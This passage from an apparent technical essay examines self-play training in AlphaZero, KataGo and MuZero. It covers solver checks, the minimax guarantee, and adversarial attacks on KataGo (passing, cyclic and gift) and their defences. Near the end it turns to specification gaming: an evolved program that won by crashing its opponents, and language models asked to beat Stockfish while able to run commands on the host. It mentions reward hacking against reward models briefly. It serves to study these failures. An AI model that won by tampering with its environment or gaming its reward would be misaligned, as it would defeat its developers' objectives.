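The refreshed labels therefore add βd log k to the gain from a single reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score under a single model returns to its starting value at d = 12.2. Using two models for half that distance each would give a gain of about 3.4.

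That calculation overstates the gain in later rounds because it assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first. It also leaves α unchanged, so fresh labels don't remove whatever errors reduce the gain from the start.

The labels are a further limit. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, new comparisons will repeat the mistake and the new reward model will learn it again. Labeling also takes human time in every round, whereas AlphaGo Zero's software recorded new results automatically. For reasoning tasks with checkable answers, DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models, partly because of reward hacking.

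In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes, who had written *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), suggested a thought experiment that helps separate two roles people can play in training. In it, a version of AlphaZero never plays itself. It learns Go only by playing against people hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some of these people are experts, and some have never played before.

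These workers affect what the program learns because it learns to exploit the weaknesses in their play, possibly with strange strategies that none of them would have thought of. It does not imitate them or do what they want. To make it play a certain way, they would have to lose on purpose whenever it did. Byrnes points out that a worker who is already certain to lose can't reward the program by playing worse, and that a worker would also have trouble rewarding a move that is only close to the desired one, or a style that emerges over a whole game.

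When people act as judges, they can approve whichever answer is closer to what they want. This gives them much more control over what the program learns, but it also makes their mistakes part of the objective. If a judge overlooks a false statement in an answer, the training signal records a bad answer as a good one. By contrast, if a worker playing Go against the program overlooks a threat, the program's win is recorded correctly, though it may be a poor guide to how the program would do against a stronger player.

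Comparisons between Go programs and language models can't show how much of the difference comes from correction by exact results, because the two also differ in available actions, opponents and what counts as success. A cleaner experiment would train the same game program twice, once on the actual results under the rules and once on a fixed network's imperfect predictions of those results. If the correction is as important as the chess example suggests, the second program should improve at first, then start losing real games while its predicted results keep improving.

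### Self-play results checked against perfect play

In chess and Go, nobody can say how many errors remain in a trained value network, because the correct values are unknown. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) therefore studies two smaller games in which a solver can calculate the best moves exactly.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with every remaining square below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses. The Chomp solver gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative whole number that doesn't belong to any position one move away. A position numbered zero is lost for the player to move, so a perfect player moves to a zero position whenever possible.

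Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on both games by self-play. They compared the programs' moves with the solver's in 60 self-play games per version and in positions reached by random legal moves. They also counted how often a player in a lost position went on to win.

| Game | Best moves in self-play | Best moves from random positions | Lost positions later won |
|---|---|---|---|
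| Connect Four | 1,700 of 2,165 (79%) | 33 of 56 (59%) | 117 of 814 (14%) |
| Chomp, 9×10 board | 487 of 800 (61%) | 17 of 34 (50%) | 15 of 487 (3%) |
| Chomp, 10×11 board | 484 of 1,021 (47%) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 21 of 484 (4%) |

In all three cases, the program was less accurate in random positions than in those from its own games, as one would expect if finished games mainly correct its evaluations of the positions that occur in them. The evidence is suggestive, especially in Connect Four, but the random samples are small, and random positions may be harder for other reasons.

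Some of the mistakes in Connect Four may also be harmless. The solver scores a quick win higher than a slow one, but AlphaZero's reward is the same for both.

Kong and colleagues also trained a version with help from the solver. They added a training term that encouraged the network to choose the solver's moves, and left the search and value targets unchanged. On the 10×11 Chomp board, this version chose a best move all 793 times in its own games, but only 29 times out of 35 in random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that a program that always plays perfectly may get little training on positions that perfect play never reaches. The 9×10 board doesn't fit this pattern, since the assisted version chose a best move there 95% of the time in its own games and every time in 34 random positions.

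One possible remedy is to train on a wider range of positions. Kong and colleagues mention Go-Exploit, a method by Trudeau and Bowling that addresses the shortage of training on positions deep in the game, but they did not compare it with their own method.

Lack of visits can't explain all the errors, however. On both rectangular Chomp boards, the unassisted program's first move was a mistake in all 60 games, even though every game passes through the starting position. In Connect Four, its first mistake came within the first two moves on average. The same program made no mistakes on its winning turns in the sample games on square Chomp boards, so Kong and colleagues don't think a fault in their software is to blame. They did not vary the amount of search or the design of the network, and changing either might reduce the errors.

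The results that the value network learns from may be part of the explanation. In Connect Four, 117 of the 814 lost positions ended in a win for the player who should have lost. Training on these games would label those positions +1, although their correct value is −1. Even if the other 697 positions all ended in losses, the average label would be about −0.71, and any draws would raise it further. As with White's score in self-play chess, more games of the same quality would not correct this average.

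Kong and colleagues counted these cases in games by the finished programs, so the proportion may have differed during training. Better move choices did not always reduce it. In Connect Four, the solver-assisted version chose a best move 85% of the time, but players in lost positions went on to win 17% of the time, slightly more often than before.

The software scored all of these games correctly. In each of the 117 positions, the opponent, which was the same program, had a forced win and failed to convert it.

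## Opponents produced by self-play

A perfect opponent would have converted those 117 wins, so the games would have given the network correct labels. Self-play can't supply a perfect opponent, but its opponent is well matched to the player at every stage of training, and much of AlphaZero's progress depends on this match.

### What a copy of the player contributes

A game teaches little if its result is a foregone conclusion. When one side wins with probability p, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

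−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of an even game carries 1 bit of information. If one side wins 76% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points, the result carries about 0.80 bits. If one side wins 99% of the time, it carries only 0.08 bits, so a program would need about 12 such games to get as much information as from one even game.

AlphaZero began by moving at random. It would have lost almost every game against Stockfish, and its good and bad moves would all have received the same label of −1. It played against a copy of itself instead, so each side had a fair chance of winning throughout training.

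Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, make a similar point about the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change the network's weights. Under Elo's formula, the effect of a small improvement on the chance of winning, p, is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 in an even game and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the signal is about 25 times weaker. Self-play avoids this problem by producing opponents of increasing strength, which form a curriculum that needs no teacher. Symmetry between the sides helps. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that in an asymmetric setup, where one language model sets problems for another, a capable enough setter can stop the solver from learning anything useful.

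A copy also exploits any mistake it can. In the rook sacrifice example, Black's wins lowered the value estimate until the program almost stopped playing the sacrifice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) expect that self-play has already found most exploits that are easy to discover and made the program immune to them. Self-play protects only against attacks that the copy can find.

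The third contribution comes from the scoring. The two sides' results always add up to zero, so their average stays at zero throughout training, and two copies of AlphaZero can't raise it by cooperating. A language model, by contrast, can raise its average score from a reward model without giving better answers, because no other player loses what it gains.

The drawback is that the average training result doesn't measure progress. Developers have to measure it in matches against other players. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that match results provide only a relative ranking, which can change with the set of players. According to KataGo's training site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. The project includes a variety of networks in the rating games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

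### The minimax guarantee

Two-player zero-sum games offer a guarantee that most other games lack. Let v(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average result when the players use the policies π₁ and π₂. Then

max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of v(π₁, π₂)] = v*

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so committing first is not a disadvantage. Their shared value, v*, is called the value of the game. A player with an optimal policy gets at least v* on average against every opponent, including one who knows the policy. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a perfect player averages at least a draw against any opponent, however unusual their style.

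When both players use optimal policies, neither can gain by changing only their own policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The best response to a weaker policy is the opponent policy that holds it to its lowest expected result, and the weaker policy's exploitability is how far that result falls below v*.

If self-play reached an equilibrium, it would not matter that the program had played only against itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but AlphaZero's procedure is not one of them. Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong.

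The optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move at random a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent. Suppose each round of training instead finds the best reply to the current player. If the first player always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each player beats the previous one in every game. After 300 rounds the program is back at rock, but a developer who tested each player only against the previous one would have recorded 300 improvements in a row.

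Smaller steps do not solve the problem. Suppose the program uses the update rule from the earlier examples, which multiplies each move's probability by exp(q/λ), with λ = 1. It starts close to the optimum, with rock at 34.3% and paper and scissors at just over 32.8% each. Paper does best against this player, so its probability grows. The most likely move is paper after four rounds, at about 35%, then scissors after eight, at 36.5%, and rock again after twelve, at 39%. The program is then further from the optimum than when it started. An opponent who always plays paper would average 0.015 points per game against the first version and nearly 0.09 against the last.

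One remedy is to keep the old players as opponents. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each new player is the best reply to the mixture of all earlier ones. If the first player is rock, the next is paper. Paper is still the best reply to one rock and one paper. Against one rock and three papers, scissors averages +0.5 and paper +0.25, so the next player is scissors. The runs of each move keep getting longer, but each move's share of the whole history approaches a third. The guarantee applies to the mixture, while the latest player still plays a single move and is easy to beat. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly trains on games from about 20 rounds, but in each of those games a network played only itself.

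In chess and Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, players move in turn and see the whole position, so an optimal policy does not have to randomize. Imperfect players can still form cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

### How common cycles are

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each player has a rating and the result between two players is the difference between their ratings. In such a game, a player that beats its predecessor also beats everyone the predecessor beat, so self-play makes steady progress. A game is cyclic if each player's results against all the others average to zero, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

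A ranking by average score can hide the cyclic part. Suppose program A beats B by 0.6 points on average, B beats C by 0.6, and A beats C by 0.3. Averaged over all three programs, with each program's score against itself counted as 0, A scores 0.3, B scores 0 and C scores −0.3, so the ranking is A, B, C. The differences between these ratings give expected margins of 0.3 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C, and 0.6 for A over C. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves A ahead of B by 0.3, B ahead of C by 0.3, and C ahead of A by 0.3, a purely cyclic pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors.

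Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training methods on games modelled on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited resources and strategies often beat one another in cycles. Methods that kept a population of players and trained new ones against a calculated mixture of them did far better than self-play. The researchers also warn that a player that seems dominated by the others may belong to a cycle whose remaining members nobody has observed yet.

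Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) compare the structure of real games to a spinning top, with one dimension for absolute strength and another for cycles, as *A-PSRO* (2023) describes it. They argue, according to Wang and colleagues, that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so the top narrows towards its upper end. On this view, self-play may cycle between strategies early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to players who are bad at Go.

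### The passing attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this by training programs solely to beat KataGo. Their method, victim-play, resembles AlphaZero's training with two changes. The new program, the adversary, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it trains only on positions where it is to move. During its search, the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could submit any position to that network and read its output, but they did not use its weights. In the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

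An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn almost nothing from the results. Its training therefore began against an early checkpoint from KataGo's own training and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary wins 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, a version roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary claims a small corner and scatters stones through the much larger area that KataGo controls. Human players would treat those stones as dead and give KataGo the area, but under Tromp-Taylor rules the stones stop that area from counting for KataGo. KataGo passes, and the adversary then passes to end the game. The adversary wins on the points in its corner.

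The pass was a blunder under Tromp-Taylor, the ruleset KataGo had trained on and was configured to use, although a Go player might object that KataGo won that game in every sense that matters to people. KataGo could have captured the stones first and won easily.

Training this adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack mostly fails once KataGo searches even a little, unless the adversary simulates KataGo's search exactly. An adversary that did so won 88% of games when KataGo used eight simulations per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked the attack with a simple patch that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched KataGo was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 simulations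 per move.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary found a different weakness, unrelated to passing or unusual scoring.

The adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and encircles that ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not take them. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the adversary captures the whole ring, often just one move before.

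| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but the adversary still wins more often than not. More search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't remove the weakness, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the ring, and the capture may be many moves ahead.

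The adversary used only 600 simulations per move, and more simulations did not help. Its training took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. By the Elo formula, a 97.3% score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, but no single rating can describe a player that also loses to amateurs. The spinning-top picture seemed to exclude such a large cycle at KataGo's level. Czarnecki and colleagues could still be right about typical pairs of strong players, since the adversary is a rare strategy that took a deliberate search to find.

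Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and could then play it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another program trained in AlphaZero's style, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players have since beaten both programs with the cyclic strategy, which suggests that all three share the underlying weakness, even though the adversary's exact moves work best against KataGo.

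KataGo's developer knew about the misjudgement before anyone turned it into an attack. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by the user RobertJasiek, the developer says he tested other programs in about 2020 or 2021, when the weakness was first noticed, and found the same errors in Leela Zero and ELF. By editing positions one stone at a time, he found that the error appears when an added connection closes a group into a ring, but not when a group merely surrounds another.

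### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had already trained an opponent against a version of AlphaZero built at DeepMind. They wanted a general way to estimate exploitability, which cannot be calculated exactly in large games because it requires a best response. But once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a problem for a single learner, and AlphaZero-style training can be used to search for a good response.

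The method was first tested on games small enough to calculate exactly how much an opponent could win. In Leduc poker, a player was trained with a standard learning algorithm. A near-optimal opponent won about 0.72 points per game against it, while an opponent trained to exploit it won an average of about 2.2, or 93% of the theoretical maximum. Play against the near-optimal opponent therefore revealed only about a third of the player's weakness.

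Wang and colleagues report that the attack on AlphaZero in Go won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The KataGo results are stronger evidence because they hold at settings where KataGo is clearly superhuman, and anyone can download the program and repeat the games.

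### Defences and renewed attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He explained in the forum thread that the network first improved in positions shortly before the capture, and that the correction would need several more rounds to spread back to earlier positions. Expert iteration can be expected to repair an error this way, because once the network evaluates the final positions correctly, a search from a few moves earlier can reach them and produce better training targets.

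By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 simulations per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different cyclic strategy.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more of this training, or a different kind of defence, could stop new adversaries as well as old ones. The table shows the main results.

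| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with positions from both attacks added | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
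| A transformer in place of KataGo's network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one of these that does not use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. KataGo's developer points out, in a discussion of the research summary *Beyond the Board*, that similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes the rule irrelevant. The network's predictions for these positions do not change when the superko setting changes, so it has apparently learned that the rule never matters there. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so a longer search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

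In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games and continued to resist the earlier ones well. A new adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, and that used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, still won 81% of games at 512 simulations. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence made the attack considerably harder.

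The new attacks vary the size of the ring, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle, but when the network learns to defend against one, it gains only limited protection against the others.

### Why the weakness survives self-play

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program learned only from its own games and reached about the level of top human players at 32,768 simulations per move. The original adversary, which had never played the new program, still won 2.5% of games against it at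 512 simulations, and a retrained version won 78% even at 65,536.

Convolution is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only one opponent, with the same strength and way of reasoning as its own, may explore less and learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails on groups that form rings.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that self-play can't be the whole explanation either, and that network design affects the weakness. They trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On 24 games from the cyclic adversary, the attack had a 70% probability of succeeding against their convolutional network and a 24% probability against one that mixed convolution with transformer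 layers. The sample is small, and both networks are far weaker than KataGo.

Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play. KataGo's developer gives this explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. He says self-play explores ordinary fights between groups reasonably well, but cyclic groups are too rare to provide enough data, and lessons from ordinary fights do not carry over to them. The possible fights around a ring are also extremely varied, so each adversary can settle on one or two errors and leave many others undiscovered. The same lack of data affects value estimates in positions that finished games seldom reach, but here an opponent can steer the game into such positions.

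Self-play alone creates little pressure to close the gap. A program that misjudges rings does not try to build them around its opponent's stones, because its evaluation shows no gain from doing so. Since both sides have the weakness and neither attacks it, it doesn't affect their results against each other. Training may even add weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on KataGo's latest network also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one.

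Methods that train against a population of varied opponents might do better. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares several of them in a two-player game by training a new opponent against each finished player. Players from population methods were generally harder to exploit than one pretrained without an opponent, but the new opponent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. Wang and colleagues also mention methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, which have succeeded in poker and the board game Stratego. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can produce a Go program as strong as KataGo without this kind of weakness.

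### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million games to KataGo's continuing training since November 2020, and the project added strong new networks in March and April 2026. The April network is larger than its predecessors, has the highest reliable rating, and now helps to generate the self-play games. Earlier releases also improved the software, including a version from April 2025 that records additional data about the value of individual moves. KataGo remains a standard opponent. For example, *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses version 1.18.2 for its Go games.

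This evidence doesn't show whether the weakness is gone. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Later networks have had more training, including on cyclic positions if the developers kept those in the mix, so the old adversaries would probably do badly against them. But each earlier defence also worked against old adversaries until someone trained a new one. The published ratings don't resolve this, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to attack each other's rings.

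### A correct score and an incomplete player

KataGo lost these games because it played poorly in positions that training had hardly covered, not because it hacked its reward. Its objective was to win under fixed rules, and the software scored the games correctly. That objective would have penalized these blunders if they had occurred often enough in training.

The adversary is harder to reconcile with the idea that exact results make an objective trustworthy. It learned with almost the same algorithm as KataGo, under the same rules and from equally exact results. The main difference was the opponent. KataGo became superhuman at Go by training against itself, while the adversary trained against a fixed KataGo and became very good at beating it but remained bad at Go. Its trainers wanted that result, but if they had wanted a strong Go player, its 97% win rate would have been a badly misleading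 proxy.

The opponent is part of the objective. A win against a given player is an exact result, but it is only a proxy for being able to beat anyone. A copy of the program that keeps improving is a much better proxy than a fixed opponent because it removes each exploit soon after the program finds it, but it is still a proxy. Kong and colleagues, whose solver exposed AlphaZero's mistakes in Connect Four, cite a distinction between champions and experts. A champion can beat all its rivals without knowing the right move in every kind of position, a description that fits KataGo well.

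How much this matters depends on what people want from the program. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to find. By that measure KataGo did fairly well at first. Amateurs and professionals used it for years, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Once the cyclic strategy was public, though, a human player could carry it out by hand, so the difficulty of finding it no longer protected KataGo.

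In the argument that repetition is safe, the opponent's improvement alongside the player explains why average strength keeps rising and why the score can't be inflated. It doesn't guarantee strength against opponents who play differently. Only an equilibrium strategy would guarantee that, and the attacks show that KataGo's strategy is not close to one.

### Games with partners and games with several players

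Outside two-player zero-sum games, even the equilibrium is much less useful. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, give each other a limited number of hints and share a single score. Agents trained by self-play can raise their average score by developing a code, in which a hint about red cards might mean "play your oldest card". The score is exact and the code does improve it, but a partner who hasn't learned the code will misunderstand the hint.

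Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show how a strategy learned in self-play can fail with a new partner. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores the maximum of 1. But two programs trained separately will probably settle on different levers. They match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

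Other-play finds that choice by randomly relabelling the equivalent levers for one of the players during training, which makes arbitrary agreements useless. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, and separately trained programs then cooperate much better. The method changes only the assumption about the partner, not the rules or the scoring.

The minimax guarantee does not extend to Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them simultaneously. Two players can both gain at a third's expense, so success depends on who cooperates with whom. A player can follow one equilibrium perfectly and still do badly if the other six follow different conventions, and self-play does not reward a program for learning the conventions that people use.

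AlphaZero doesn't need human games to learn Go, but in Diplomacy a program can use them to learn what kind of players it will meet. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore used human games to train a program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. They first trained a policy to imitate those games, then penalized the search and the self-play training for moving too far from it. This penalty is always measured from the same imitation policy, whereas AlphaZero's is measured from the latest network. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the program scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games.

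## Fixed rules and a player that can only make moves

A Diplomacy program can misjudge the other six players, but it can only write orders for its own units. In Go, chess and Hex, a player is just as strictly limited to making moves. The argument that optimization can be repeated safely depends on this restriction.

Rules are closed when they meet four conditions:

- The player chooses from a finite list of legal moves.
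- Software computes the consequences of each move exactly.
- The player cannot alter the software that computes the result.
- Nothing the player does has an effect outside the game.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that DeepMind built into AlphaGo Zero, which someone would have to replace for the program to learn another game. Most of the list concerns the fixed rules of the game. The program has a perfect simulator that works out the position after any sequence of moves, supplies the legal moves and scores any simulation that reaches the end of a game. The list also includes the scoring method and the limit of 722 moves per game.

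The remaining items only make learning easier. The network's input has the shape of the board, and training uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning. DeepMind gave the program no advice about good moves. DeepMind even let it fill its own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive), a move that all earlier programs had excluded.

The search divides its simulations among a finite list of moves. A 19×19 board has 361 points, so AlphaGo Zero's network needs only 362 move probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. The list also limits what training can discover, because each of these outputs can only represent a move.

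Because the rules determine the exact result of each move, the search can look far ahead without accumulating errors about the position. After ten simulated moves, it reaches the same position that those moves would produce in a real game, though it may evaluate that position incorrectly.

Because the game has no outside effects, losing does no harm. One side lost each of AlphaGo Zero's millions of training games, but the games used up only computing time. The program could therefore try disastrous moves as often as exploration required.

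A player that cannot alter the scoring software can get more wins only by reaching more positions that the rules score as wins. This restriction protects the objective, though it does not help the search.

### Searching without the rules

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model instead of an exact simulator (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The model converts the current board, or the latest screens of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board position.

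MuZero checks the legality of moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, though the network soon learns to give them low probabilities because they never occur in its games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero plans with learned rules, but the games it plays and trains on follow the exact rules. Software rejects illegal moves, carries out the chosen move and records the winner.

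Those games correct the model. Training takes a position from a recorded game, feeds the model the next five moves that the players actually made, and compares its predictions with what happened. It adjusts the network to reduce

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the starting position and each of the five moves, and the last term again discourages large weights. The policy error measures the difference from the move probabilities that the search produced at that point in the real game.

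Suppose MuZero's search recommends a bishop capture in chess because its model fails to predict Black's recapture. After both moves, the model predicts a value of +0.5 for White. In the real game, Black recaptures and wins, so the correct label is −1 and the value error is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25. Training reduces this error by changing both the value estimate and the part of the model that predicts the effects of the two moves. If White never plays the capture in a real game, this mistake may remain.

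In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% matches a human tester. The mean was 4,999%, though a few very high scores can inflate a mean. It beat the previous best method in 42 games.

The learned model also worked well in Go searches longer than those used in training. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with ten seconds it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari.

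The training target is also less exact for Atari. Because games can last up to 30 minutes, the target combines the points scored over the next several moves with the search's estimate of later points, rather than using the final result. Real play still corrects the estimates, but each correction covers only part of the game.

### Where the learned model fails

Strong play doesn't require an accurate model of every position. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues compared MuZero's model with the true one in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents for each task and measured the difference between the model's predicted reward for a sequence of actions and the real reward.

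The predictions were nearly exact one step ahead but became worse over longer sequences, even for actions that MuZero would choose. Errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made very inaccurate predictions about the stronger policies that the same agents learned later. A search could therefore find a better way of playing without identifying it as better.

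He and colleagues then tested the model without the network's guidance, giving every action the same initial probability and replacing the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in the other two tasks. The search performed better when the network's move probabilities guided it, partly because it then stayed with actions for which the model was more accurate.

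In MuZero, guidance from the network also helps keep the search where the learned model is reliable. A search that departs from the network's policy may waste time on poor moves, but with exact rules it still simulates those moves correctly. With a learned model, it may also plan around events that can't happen. The penalty for departing from the policy shrinks as a search gets longer, so a very long search could reach states where the model is unreliable.

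The experiments in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) are consistent with this. More simulations improved play in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors in the model may be responsible.

To examine those errors, they trained another network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several moves but were blurry by the 20th. Atari pictures deteriorated sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball. The final network was also worse at representing positions from early training, which no longer came up in its own games.

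One Gomoku search tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point, and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The picture of each position was blurry, but the model still estimated that Black would win after White's illegal five in a row. In a larger sample, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. In Go, the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others, so averaging also reduced the errors.

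These results come from small networks and simple tasks, so the exact error rates may not apply to DeepMind's MuZero. A related test suggests that programs that learn rules from examples can still have gaps in their knowledge of the rules that ordinary games don't reveal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) looks for sequences of chess moves that cause generative models to predict an illegal next move. In all the models tested, attempts to move a piece that could not move were among the most common errors.

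Such errors weaken MuZero's play but don't change its objective. If the model predicts an illegal escape from checkmate, MuZero may allow the mate, and the game software will record a loss. Real results can therefore correct a program even if its search simulates the game inexactly, as long as the actual games follow the rules exactly.

### Players that can do more than move

The other conditions are harder to relax. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes a tournament from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students submitted programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student evolved a neural network using a method researchers had previously applied to Othello.

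The network could name squares extremely far from the rest of the game, and evolution favored this because it won many matches. The opposing programs ran out of memory when they tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, and the resulting crash counted as a forfeit.

The winning condition was the same for every entrant, but the number of possible moves had no practical limit, and a move could affect an opponent's computer as well as its position on the board. An Othello player cannot do this because the board has only 64 squares. The case suggests that the form of the output made this possible, although the tournament was a class project and not a controlled comparison.

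In the more recent *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research asked language models to win at chess against Stockfish. The models could enter moves and also run commands on the machine that hosted the game. They had almost no chance of winning by playing well.

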